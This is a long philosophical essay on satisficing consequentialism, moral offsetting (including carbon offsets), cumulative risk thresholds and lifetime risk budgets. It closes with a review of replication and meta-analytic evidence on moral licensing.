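Mulgan argues that if satisficing is to differ much from maximizing, it must allow Mary to throw the light sandbag. Shooting Bob leaves one more person alive than throwing the light sandbag, so satisficing must also allow her to shoot him, even though she could save everyone by throwing the heavy sandbag.

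Ben Bradley gives a version that doesn't involve murder. If an agent stays on her couch, the outcome will be worth 100. Instead, she gets up and intervenes for no reason, which lowers its value to 20. If the absolute threshold is 20 or lower, she has acted rightly. A comparative threshold of 60% would forbid this, but it would still let her lower the value to 60. Bradley calls such acts the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

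A lifetime total has the same flaw, because it lets an agent do more harm the more good she has already done. Suppose the standard is 60 units and an agent has done 10 units of good on each of nine occasions. Her total is then 90, so on the tenth occasion she could destroy 30 units of someone else's welfare and still meet the standard.

Counting harm more heavily reduces how much harm an agent may do, but it does not solve the problem. If each unit of harm counts w times, an agent who has done G units of good may destroy up to (G − 60)/w units. If w is 3, the agent with 90 units may destroy 10 instead of 30, but a great philanthropist with 300 may still destroy 80.

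A comparative threshold doesn't always stop good acts from offsetting harmful ones either. John, Askell and Wilkinson argue in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* that it rules out most offsetting, because the agent could usually do the good act without the harmful one. The harmful act therefore makes things just as much worse whether or not she offsets it. This argument works if we judge the harmful act by itself. But if her whole record only has to be worth 60% of the best one available, and the best is worth 100 units, then a record with 90 units of good and 30 of harm still passes, because its net value is 60.

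### Asking what it would cost to do better

Turri replies to Mulgan that throwing the light sandbag was never good enough. On his proposal, an agent has not done enough if she could have brought about something better without sacrificing "something of appreciable personal importance". Mary can throw the heavy sandbag without sacrificing anything, so she has to. The agent on the couch loses nothing by staying there, so she is not permitted to get up and make things worse.

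Turri anticipates a version in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy bag would paralyse her. His condition then no longer requires her to throw it. He answers that the condition is only necessary, so meeting it doesn't prove that another option is permissible, and that it isn't clear she must accept paralysis. This answer is fair for the light sandbag but much less convincing for shooting Bob, which seems wrong even if throwing the heavy bag would paralyse Mary.

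*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) develops a similar idea in response to Bradley. Bradley had objected that a theory that lets agents fall short of the best whenever doing better involves some self-sacrifice would permit them to prevent much better outcomes for their own convenience. Rogers therefore requires the sacrifice to be significant relative to what is at stake. Mulgan, replying to Turri, had objected that theories of this kind are not really consequentialist because they define duties partly by losses to agents. Rogers answers that a loss to the agent is itself one of the outcomes of her act.

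Both proposals deal with truly gratuitous harm. But Turri's condition revives the problem of repetition when it is applied one act at a time. If a $200 evening out is not of appreciable importance, Timmerman's Lisa has to keep rescuing children until she has lost nearly everything. If it is, the condition doesn't require her to save even the first child. Turri doesn't define "appreciable importance" and admits that the term is somewhat vague.

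Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), revives Mulgan's objection against a different repair, Richard Yetter Chappell's "willpower satisficing". On this view, an agent must do at least as much good as she could with some reasonable level of effort. If she chooses to make more effort, she must do as much good as she can with that effort. The second requirement handles Joe Horton's case, in which someone can go into a collapsing building and save one child or two, losing both arms either way. She may decline to go in, but if she goes in she must save both children.

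In Slater's counterexamples, the better option takes slightly more effort. Suppose an agent need not do anything, but 5 points of effort would produce 10 units of good and slightly more would produce 10,000. Chappell's rule permits her to produce only 10, because that is the most she can do with 5 points. If the easier option involves murdering Bob and the harder one involves pushing a sandbag, the rule permits her to murder him.

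The most promising repair Slater considers requires the agent to choose the harder option whenever the extra good is large enough to justify the extra effort. He objects with the case of an agent who hates Bob. She can reach a gun or a sandbag only by a path on which she will lose her legs, so she is permitted to do nothing. She hates Bob so much that choosing the sandbag would take enormous willpower, so the repaired rule also permits her to shoot him.

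Rogers's test handles the first of these cases, since a little extra effort is not a significant sacrifice when a life is at stake. The agent who hates Bob may be harder for him to handle, if resisting the urge would really make her life go worse. Slater's case also shows why adjusting the threshold keeps failing. The agent is permitted to do nothing and let ten people die, but not to shoot Bob, which would save the ten and kill one. No threshold for the amount of good can account for both judgments, because shooting Bob has the better outcome and so meets any threshold that doing nothing meets. Something other than the amount of good must rule out the shooting.

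### Whether a good act can make a harmful one permissible

Foerster sets three conditions for genuine offsetting. The bad act must still be harmful when the agent does the good one, she must be able to do the good act without the bad one, and she must do the good act in order to offset the bad one. Someone who has to step on your foot to rescue five people isn't offsetting, because she fails the second condition. Jeff meets it, because he could donate the $200 without eating meat.

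He then asks which moral theories would allow Jeff's donation to make his meat eating permissible.

| Theory | Foerster's verdict on wrongness offsetting |
|---|---|
| Maximizing, possibilist | impossible, because the agent could do the good act alone |
| Maximizing, actualist | possible, if she would do the good act only along with the bad one |
| Satisficing, each act | impossible, because other acts are irrelevant |
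| Satisficing, whole life | possible, if her acts together do enough good |
| Rules judged by the results of compliance | arguably impossible |
| Rules judged by the results of acceptance | possibly, if people obey an easier code more often |
| Kantian ethics | arguably impossible, except perhaps for imperfect duties |

Applying a satisficing theory to whole lives instead of single acts is therefore enough to let good acts excuse harmful ones. People who adopt a lifetime standard to give agents some freedom about when to help also allow this, even if they don't want to.

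One could restrict which good acts can offset a wrong. Foerster lists possible requirements, including that the good act resemble the bad one, that the moral reasons for it be two or three times as strong, or that it go beyond duty. In *Moral Indulgences*, Chan and Crummett (2019) adopt the last of these, defining a moral indulgence as a case where someone does wrong and offsets it with a supererogatory act that does more good than the wrong did harm. But a supererogatory act toward a stranger benefits the victim no more than any other gift to a stranger, so it is hard to see why it should remove the victim's complaint.

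Foerster is more optimistic that blame can be offset. He uses Julia Markovits's view that an act is praiseworthy to the extent that the agent's motives match the reasons that make it right. Jeff's donation is right because it helps animals, so he earns no praise if he donates only to keep his moral record clean. He earns some if he also cares about animals. Foerster thinks that even 5% of the usual praise for giving a kidney to a stranger could outweigh Jeff's blame for eating meat. Jeff's record might then be good overall, but the meat eating would still be wrong. People also often treat a good record as an excuse for the next bad act, but that is a separate, psychological matter.

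### Cancelling a harm and helping someone else instead

Some good acts prevent a harm altogether. Askell gives the example of someone who takes another person's yoghurt from the fridge and replaces it before the owner gets home. John and colleagues imagine Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot and catches it in time. If he misses, he can compensate her by paying her hospital bills. He could also donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, but that wouldn't compensate Gemma.

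Catching the brick leaves Gemma with nothing to complain about. Paying her bills gives her something he owes her, but he has still injured her. The donation leaves her with a broken foot and an unpaid bill, however many other feet it saves. John and colleagues report one exception from Victor Tadros. If two wrongdoers can each compensate the other's victim more efficiently than their own, they may have to swap. This does not support helping unrelated people instead, because both victims are still compensated in the swap.

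This matters most in practice for carbon emissions. Broome very roughly estimates that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, shortening other people's lives by some months in total, or a day or two for each year of emissions. That person could offset all of it for a few hundred dollars a year, but a tuberculosis charity could use the same money to cure someone and extend their life by years or decades.

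If only total good mattered, she should keep emitting and give the money to the charity. Broome agrees that this would do more good but thinks she should still offset, because her emissions do an injustice to the people they harm, and curing someone else's tuberculosis doesn't change that. She could not compensate the victims individually, since they include much of the world's population over a long period. Offsetting avoids this difficulty, in his view, because it prevents the harm rather than compensating for it. If she removes a tonne for each tonne she emits, she adds nothing to the warming and harms nobody.

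### Whose harm the offset reduces

In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) argues that Broome reaches a plausible verdict for the wrong reason. In his example, a villain's machine is about to give an innocent person an electric shock, which will hurt more if there is more weight on a scale. A bystander puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes off a blue one. This seems permissible, but taking off the blue weight does not stop the red one from doing harm, because the shock is still worse than it would be without the red weight.

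In a second example, the bystander prevents the villain's shock and then gives the victim an identical one. This seems wrong, even though the victim is again no worse off than if the bystander had stayed away. Deigan explains this by proposing that people must not let their net contribution to any particular harm be positive. The bystander who swaps weights adds nothing, on balance, to the shock that was coming anyway, whereas the bystander who gives a new shock is responsible for all of that shock.

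Like a lifetime total, Deigan's constraint applies to a pattern of acts, but it counts only contributions to the same harm. The bystander may add the red weight if they also remove the blue one, so anyone who judged the first act alone would condemn it too soon.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether a pair of acts can be permissible when one imposes an excessive risk and the other reduces risk by the same amount, and they answer that it sometimes can. John and colleagues describe Barry and Cullity's case of two rivers, each with a town downstream. Someone's boat adds toxins to one river, and she uses an extractor to remove the same amount from the other. The total risk is unchanged, but the first town is in more danger, and the second town's gain doesn't justify that. If she had run the extractor in the first river instead, its people would have been no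 worse off.

Scholars disagree about which of these carbon offsetting resembles. John and colleagues argue that the weather is so chaotic that planting trees in the Congo Basin in June cannot undo the effects of a flight over the Atlantic in May. The flight and the planting each change when and where storms form decades later, so some people suffer who would otherwise have been safe, and others escape harm. John and colleagues compare the passenger to Marvin, an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere.

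Orri Stefánsson raises a similar objection against Barry and Cullity. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they reply that an act can change who suffers without making anyone's prospects worse. They give the example of a lottery in which you shake the bag before someone draws a ball, and they defend it in *Another Shake of the Bag*. The shake may change whose ball comes out, but it doesn't worsen anyone's chances.

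John and colleagues don't think equal prospects are enough. Suppose Carolina, a mercenary, fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians in about 30 seconds. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk of death by as much as the bullets raised it. She has still acted wrongly. This is a serious problem for the view that restoring everybody's chances always makes a harmful act permissible. It is less clear that the case condemns the passenger, who isn't trying to kill anyone, although John and colleagues hold that the two cases have the same causal structure.

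According to the abstract of a talk by Barry in Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), whether emitting and offsetting is permissible can also depend on how the emissions are offset. A person can remove carbon from the air or pay to prevent emissions that somebody else would have made. Broome recommends paying for prevention because it is cheap and practical, but Deigan is somewhat sceptical that it is enough.

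### From a paper cut to a murder

John and colleagues also offer a general argument against offsetting a harm by sparing other people a similar one. Suppose that a suitable donation can make at least one minor wrong permissible, such as giving someone a paper cut. We can arrange wrongs in a series from the paper cut to murder, each only negligibly worse than the one before. If a donation can offset one wrong, it seems that some larger donation can offset the next, and so on until a donation can offset murder.

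To avoid this conclusion, one must deny that the series exists, deny that "at least as seriously wrong" is transitive, accept a sharp cut-off somewhere, or say that such donations never make a wrong permissible. John and colleagues take the last option. They add that someone who has already flown may still have a duty to donate, and they suspect that people confuse this duty with permission to fly.

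The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, which Elson used against Tenenbaum and Raffman. A defender of offsetting can answer it in the same way, by saying that there is a cut-off between paper cuts and murders even if nobody can locate it. So the argument does not prove that offsetting always fails, but it does count against a lifetime total that treats harms as negative units, because such a total has no cut-off and lets a large enough surplus offset any harm.

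### Violating a constraint to prevent one's own violations

A constraint is a rule that forbids some kind of act, such as killing, even when breaking it would do more good. Someone might accept constraints but aim to violate them as few times as possible over a whole life. The philosopher Frances Kamm tests this idea with an agent who has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He now regrets it, but can stop the bomb only by shooting a sixth person and putting the body over it.

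Suppose a man has done something that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth. If he shoots, he will have killed one person in his life instead of five, but Kamm thinks he still may not do it. This is awkward for the common explanation that constraints tell each agent to minimize her own wrongdoing, because he would kill fewer people by shooting. Kamm instead explains the constraint by the sixth person's right not to be killed for other people's benefit, which the man's earlier crime against the five does not weaken.

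Later writers discuss this as the intrapersonal version of the "paradox of deontology", the puzzle of how a theory that treats killing as so serious a wrong can forbid a killing that would prevent several more. A defender of the shooting can argue that the five also have rights against this agent, and that he has a special duty to save them because he put them in danger. That duty may well require a great deal of him, perhaps even covering the bomb with his own body, but it is harder to see how it could entitle him to use someone else's body.

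The case for minimizing is weaker still when the agent has yet to choose whether to commit the later violations. Suppose she expects to kill five people tomorrow unless she kills one today, though she could kill nobody. An actualist who takes her future choices as given might tell her to kill the one, just as an actualist tells Professor Procrastinate to decline the review. The advice is much less attractive here because someone else would die on account of the wrong she expects to do.

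Promises give way to other duties more readily than the prohibition on killing does. A person who has carelessly made six promises and can keep either one or the other five should usually keep the five, and she owes the sixth person an apology and perhaps compensation. A standard therefore need not treat every duty to a particular person as equally strict.

### A floor and a total

These arguments suggest a standard in two parts, and conduct has to meet both:

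1. *The floor.* No act may inflict an unjustified harm on anyone or break a duty the agent owes to a particular person. In applying this, the judge counts whatever the agent does to cancel that same harm, and any release the other person gives her, but ignores the good she does for others.
2. *The total.* The good she does over the whole record must reach a set amount, with the occasions left to her.

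Self-defence and consent can justify a harm. A much greater good sometimes can too, but only if the harm is needed to bring it about. Most people would allow someone to punch an innocent person if that were the only way to save a thousand lives. Offsetting is different, because Jeff can donate without eating meat.

No act in the earlier ten-occasion example did any harm. The table below adds records that include a harmful act, with the total still set at 60.

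| Record | Total good | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every time | 60 | passes | passes |
| 10 six times, 0 four times | 60 | passes | passes |
| 9 nine times, 0 once | 81 | passes | passes |
| 5 every time | 50 | passes | fails |
| 10 nine times, then a harm of 30 | 60 | fails | passes |
| 10 nine times, then a harm of 10 to one person and a benefit of 10 to another | 90 | fails | passes |
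| 10 nine times, then a harm of 10 that the agent cancels before it reaches anyone | 90 | passes | passes |

The floor does not reduce the agent's freedom to choose when to help. Every harmless record that reaches 60 still passes, including the record of 81 that failed the per-act standard. The last two records contain the same total good and differ only in whether anyone is injured.

An agent who falls below the floor can't get back above it by doing more good elsewhere. She should repair the damage to the person she wronged, and her other good deeds may count in her favour when someone judges her life as a whole. A person who knows she won't meet all her obligations can practise what Foerster calls "moral triaging" by starting with those that achieve the most for the effort they take, while accepting that she still has the rest.

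The two-part standard doesn't specify exactly which harms are unjustified. Broome admits that he cannot draw that boundary, but he argues that the harm done by emissions is unjustified by listing seven features, including that the harm is serious, that people do it knowingly and mostly for their own benefit, and that they could easily avoid it. The standard also assumes, without explaining why, that people may do less than their best for strangers but may not injure them. A maximizer who rejects that distinction will see no need for a floor.

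It also permits some waste. Someone who saves one child from Horton's collapsing building when she could save two with no further sacrifice harms nobody, and she may already have met her total. Her choice would be wrong under a third requirement, never to do less good when doing more would take no extra sacrifice. But Slater points out in earlier work that a rule like this would also make it wrong for someone to take his mother to her second-favourite restaurant because he prefers it, though he didn't have to take her out at all. Limiting the rule to cases where the difference is large would help, but it would add another vague threshold.

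Finally, the floor as stated applies to harms, but many acts only risk causing harm. If taking any risk fell below the floor, even driving to work would be wrong, while if only causing actual injury did, a drunk driver who got home safely would have done nothing wrong.

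## Small risks taken many times

The obvious way to extend the floor to risky acts is a threshold, which permits an act if its risk of doing a serious wrong is low enough. The trouble is that low risks accumulate. If each of n acts has probability p of doing a serious wrong, and the results are independent of one another, the probability of at least one wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each act has an independent chance p of causing harm, the chance that n acts are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% risk taken 100 times, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one act causes harm is about 63%. Over 1,000 acts, the chance of harm rises to 99.996%. Yet every one of these acts is permissible under a per-act risk threshold just above 1%. The same arithmetic applies to anything repeated, including an AI agent's tasks.

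### Two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith use this fact against absolutist theories, on which some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. When absolutists can't tell whether an act is of a forbidden kind, they need a threshold for how probable that must be before the act is ruled out. Forbidding every act that might be of that kind would rule out almost everything, and forbidding only acts certain to be of that kind would rule out almost nothing.

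Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, restates their main example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, a different ten in each case, unless you shoot him. Your moral theory tells you to kill a culpable attacker in defence of his victims, but never to kill someone who endangers them innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier, independently, has a 9% chance of being innocent. The argument then goes:

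1. Shooting the first skier carries a 9% risk of killing an innocent person. That is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot him.
2. For the same reason, you ought to shoot the second skier.
3. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
4. Shooting both carries a risk of 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. That is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both.

Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would have the whole 17% risk, so the rule seems to allow killing them with two bullets but not with one. Global norms of the kind Bales and Benn defend don't resolve the conflict, because your theory requires both shots, so neither is an optional act you could drop.

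In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to any theory on which some reason outweighs any amount of a lesser good. Suppose producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of modest poverty relief. A donor has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, each gift is a mistake when judged alone, but together they are the best use of the money.

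Huemer avoids the contradiction by denying that any reason has unlimited weight. If a wrong that is certain to occur counts W against an act, a chance p of that wrong counts p × W. Two 9% risks then count 0.18W, and two shots save twice as many people as one, so if either shot is worth taking, both are. But this approach has the same weakness as a fixed ratio used to limit sacrifice, because if an act passes once, any number of similar acts will pass. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) explores other shortcomings of a simple expected value approach to repeated choices, including its treatment of tiny probabilities.

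Tarsney starts from the assumption that a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. It then seems that a thousand people may each do the same, that one person may do it a thousand times in her life, and that she may take all thousand risks at once by pressing one button. It is a small further step to say that she may kill ten innocent people, whose names she knows, to save 10,000. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and none is easy to reject.

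The choice of threshold also needs a justification. Tarsney argues for 50% using a case in which you may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise is the best result and breaking one is the worst. Going to the game or painting when you had made no promise falls in between. If the chance that you promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Below 50%, this is no longer true. Tarsney offers this only as a minimum requirement, and concedes that a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent.

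### Judging the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold view avoids the skier dilemma if the constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 9% risk that you will wrongly kill him, and that risk is the same whether or not you shoot the other. No single person bears the 17% risk that you will wrongly kill at least one of them, so the number of bullets no longer matters either.

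Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects to applying a risk threshold to each act separately. He describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing a different drug. If each drug has a 9% chance of harming her, each falls below a 10% threshold, but together they expose her to a risk of about 25%. The natural repair is to add up the risks that each person bears and apply the threshold to the total. The threshold then becomes a sequence standard, but one that groups acts by the person they endanger.

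In a more damaging case from Huemer, a soldier in a just war has three tactics, any of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. The threshold is again 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person of a wrongful death | Expected wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
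| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

A rule that limits only the risk to each individual forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city. An adequate standard must therefore also depend on how many people the agent endangers.

### Judging the whole sequence

Another response applies the threshold to everything the agent does. Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008 that agents first eliminate every option whose total risk is too high and then choose the best of the rest. You would then shoot only one of the skiers. Lee-Stronach replies with a case of thirty patients. Each has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug harms them. Giving everyone A is clearly best, but the chance that it harms nobody is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so even a threshold as lax as 95% would rule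 it out. The doctor may not give anyone B either, because it is more dangerous for every patient, so the rule leaves her with no permissible treatment.

Huemer makes a similar point about courts. Suppose the risk threshold is 10% and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%, a thousandth of the threshold. Over a million convictions at almost that level of risk, the courts would punish about 100 innocent people, and the chance that they would punish none is practically zero. A threshold applied to the whole sequence of convictions would forbid this very cautious system.

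The probability of at least one wrong is a poor measure for such long runs because it approaches 100% and then barely changes. It is almost the same for courts that punish 100 innocent people as for courts that punish 1,000. The expected number of wrongs, n × p, keeps rising, so it is the better figure to weigh against what the courts achieve.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can use ordinary expected value. Lee-Stronach's thesis develops the approach with the example of a donor who thinks that no number of cured headaches is worth a life. Saving a life is worth 10 units, while the value of curing headaches approaches 10 but never reaches it. If $1,000 buys either a 1% chance of saving a life, worth 0.1, or a mass of cured headaches worth about 5, she should cure the headaches.

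Then she receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures still count, she is near the ceiling and another batch adds only about 0.001, so she should try to save the life. If the count restarts, the next batch is worth 5 and she should cure headaches again. Lee-Stronach says the 2019 solution works only with a principled account of whether to judge single acts or sequences.

Restarting the count at every choice strangely implies that the donor would do more good by paying the $1,000 in instalments, even if she cured exactly the same headaches. Never restarting it makes headaches she cured decades ago relevant today. Lee-Stronach suggests that the count should continue for as long as she neglects the same person's stronger claim, and restart when someone else holds that claim. If she has repeatedly passed over a man at risk of malaria, he has a complaint that a newcomer doesn't. This is only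 a sketch, but it gives a moral reason for grouping some acts together and not others.

### One drive or a hundred

Without such a reason, a per-act threshold depends on how one counts acts. Suppose the limit is 0.05% per act and each drive to work has a 0.01% chance of seriously injuring someone. Each drive is well within the limit. But accepting a job that requires a hundred drives is also an act, and its risk of about 1% exceeds the limit. A drunk driver could do the reverse and describe a journey with a 1% risk as a hundred short stretches, each within the limit at about 0.01%.

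The same difficulty affects rules for ignoring tiny risks. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines ten poisoned pills in a pile of 10 million painkillers, and a rule that lets people ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if handing over each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the rule permits ignoring all ten. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that ignoring improbable possibilities makes decisions depend on how one divides the possibilities.

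Smith decides which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they would be, meaning how much explanation they would require, and uses probabilities to weigh the remaining risks. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive would need special explanation. Handing over any particular poisoned pill would not, so dividing the risk of poisoning into less likely outcomes, one for each pill, doesn't make it ignorable. However, in Smith's system an either/or outcome is only as abnormal as its least abnormal part. A crash on at least one of a million equally safe drives is therefore no less ignorable than a crash on one, so the measure doesn't reflect how risks accumulate.

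Tarsney counts choices instead of bodily movements, with a separate choice for each thing the agent can control independently. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is then two choices, each with a 9% risk, if you could have spared either one. If you could only shoot both or neither, it is one choice with a 17% risk. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

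A per-mile limit would prevent the drunk driver's trick, since every mile of a dangerous journey is dangerous, but it would not limit how many miles anyone drives.

### Spending a lifetime risk budget

A lifetime budget limits the total risk directly. Suppose an agent may run a total risk of 1% over her life. The chance of at least one wrong is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so she stays within the budget if they add up to no more than 1%. She might divide the budget equally among 100 expected acts, at 0.01% each. Or she could limit each act to a tenth of the remaining budget, so that her threshold tightens as she uses up risk. The table assumes she takes the full amount allowed every time.

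| Act | Fixed threshold | Equal shares | A tenth of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10th | 1% | 0.01% | 0.039% |
| 23rd | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0098% |
| 100th | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000003% |
| Chance of at least one wrong in 100 acts | 63% | 1% | 1% |

Equal shares work only if she knows roughly how many acts to expect. If she performs 1,000 acts at 0.01% each, the total risk is about 9.5%. The tightening threshold keeps her total risk within 1%, however long she lives, but it allows more risk in early acts than in late ones for no moral reason. From the 23rd act on, she could not even make an ordinary drive. If she took only 0.01% risks from the start, she could make 91 drives in total.

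Both schemes also have to count risks that caused no harm. After 50 harmless drives, only future drives can still injure anyone. If she therefore restores her risk budget after each harmless act, she can take a 1% risk a hundred times, and her overall chance of causing harm is back to 63%. As with the three forks, the limit works only if she sets it in advance.

Suppose a careful woman has taken risks totalling only 0.1% and wants to take a single risk of 0.9%. The total permits this, but equal shares forbid it and the tightening threshold allows her only 0.09%. The expected harm is the same as that of 90 ordinary drives, so someone who cares only about the total has no objection. But the person she endangers can object that he would bear 90 times the risk of an ordinary drive, and that her caution towards other people did nothing for him. Her unused budget should not justify the risk, for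 the same reason that a gift to a stranger doesn't make up for injuring someone else. Rushing a dying passenger to hospital might justify it, but that might also justify it for someone with a worse record.

It is also hard to explain why the budget should cover exactly one person's life. An ambulance driver who had used up her 1% after a hundred emergency runs would have to hand the next call to a new colleague, although pedestrians would be no safer. Tarsney finds it implausible that someone could be forbidden to take a risk merely because she has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget" than another agent. Huemer makes the same complaint about jurors, since one jury might need 95% certainty of guilt and another 99%, depending on whom their members had convicted before. Counting everybody's acts together would be worse, because each conviction anywhere would push the standard of proof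 for the next one closer to certainty.

Kamm's case of the bomber counts against adding up an agent's risks on the ground that she has a special duty to limit her own wrongdoing. A better reason to add up a set of risks is that somebody can plan them together. An ambulance service chooses the routes, training and speed limits for all its drivers, so it can compare the expected number of injuries with the number of patients it saves. It should also limit the total risk to anyone it endangers repeatedly, such as a family living beside the station. Each driver still has to justify the risk she takes on each run, however many runs she has already made.

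## How people use past good deeds as excuses

A lifetime standard requires someone to keep track of a person's conduct, and that is usually the person herself. She decides which of her acts count and how much, and when she has done enough. Psychologists have tested for 25 years whether people use their good deeds to excuse bad ones.

*Moral licensing* occurs when a good act makes a worse one more likely. *Moral cleansing*, also called compensation, occurs when a bad act makes a better one more likely. *Consistency* occurs when good acts lead to more good acts, or bad acts to more bad ones. In most experiments, researchers ask some people to do, remember or imagine something good or bad, and then see whether they help or cheat more than a control group does.

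Psychologists use "licensing" both for doing less good after a good deed and for doing wrong after one. Under the two-part standard, a woman who gives less this month because she gave a lot last month may only be using the slack that the lifetime standard allows, but if she cheats someone for the same reason, she falls below the minimum required of every act.

### Monin and Miller's experiments

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller started this line of research in 2001 with three studies of prejudice. They gave some participants an easy chance to show they were not prejudiced, such as by rejecting openly prejudiced statements. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which participants picked a Black applicant for a job. Those who had shown this way that they were not prejudiced were then more likely to favour a white applicant for another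 job. Monin and Miller found a similar pattern with gender.

There are two common explanations. On the *credits* account, a good deed adds to a balance that people can later use to offset a bad one. On the *credentials* account, a good deed changes how the later act looks, so that someone who has just shown she isn't racist can see her next choice as innocent. Monin and Miller's hiring task allowed an innocent interpretation because the workplace seemed hostile to Black people or women, so a participant could say she was protecting them from it (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*).

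The original experiment found a large effect, 0.87 standard deviations. When many laboratories repeated it together, with 3,286 participants, the effect shrank to 0.15. Xiao and colleagues tried again in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan in advance. They found no support for a consistent effect, according to *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

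### What survives correction for missing studies

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*. They estimated the moral licensing effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the licensing group behaved worse than about 62% of the control group. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. The studies averaged about 81 participants, but a study needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31.

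Small studies give noisy results, so if researchers publish only the striking ones, the published average will be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*. In one, they plotted each study's effect against its margin of error to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and got −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the other, they estimated how much more likely significant results are to get into the data, adjusted for that, and got 0.18. They warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

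Ferguson and colleagues object that earlier meta-analyses included only studies in which researchers had predicted licensing. That left out most research on the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone agrees to a small request and then gets a larger one. In one such study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Foot-in-the-door studies also test licensing, since a good act comes before a chance to do another, but people in them usually act consistently with the first act.

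Ferguson and colleagues therefore pooled both kinds of study, covering 217 effects and 31,242 participants. The overall average was 0.04, close to zero, but it combined effects in opposite directions. In the table, positive numbers indicate licensing and negative numbers indicate consistency.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 licensing studies | 0.31 | not given |
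| Kuper and Bott | data from earlier meta-analyses | not given | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | chances to do something bad, such as cheating | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.004 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | a second request for help | −0.44 | −0.47 |

Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, a good deed had almost no effect (0.03) on whether people then did another. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that people help less after doing good, which a lifetime standard would often permit. There was some evidence that they cheat more, which would fall below the floor, but it disappeared after correction. Ferguson and colleagues treat the corrected figures only as a reason to think the effects are smaller than the uncorrected figures, not as the true sizes of the effects.

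Neither the credits account nor the credentials account predicted these results well. Under the credentials account, licensing should occur when the later act is ambiguous and of the same kind as the good deed. Ferguson and colleagues first treated failures to do good as ambiguous and found consistency, not licensing, in those conditions. When they instead defined ambiguous acts as those for which the person had a plausible excuse, they found no reliable effect.

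A second meta-analysis, with 132 effects and 14,443 participants, covered what people do after a bad act. People who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were more likely to do good afterwards, with an effect size of 0.27, a pattern called moral cleansing. There was no reliable evidence that one bad act leads to another. The later good deed may not help the person who was wronged.

### Repeating a random sample of the experiments

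A meta-analysis can correct only imperfectly for unpublished studies. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating a random sample of published licensing experiments that could be run online. They registered their plans in advance and used two and a half times as many participants as the original studies. The replications gave them 25 findings to compare with the originals.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
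|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents only two findings, one of them marginal. The clearer one concerned dishonest reporting of income. The five cases of consistency involved charitable giving and environmental behaviour. The original studies were also too small to be informative, because the typical study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one the replication found.

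In another well-known study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found in 2009 that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. This result also failed to replicate in the experiments described in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which had 105, 150 and 940 participants.

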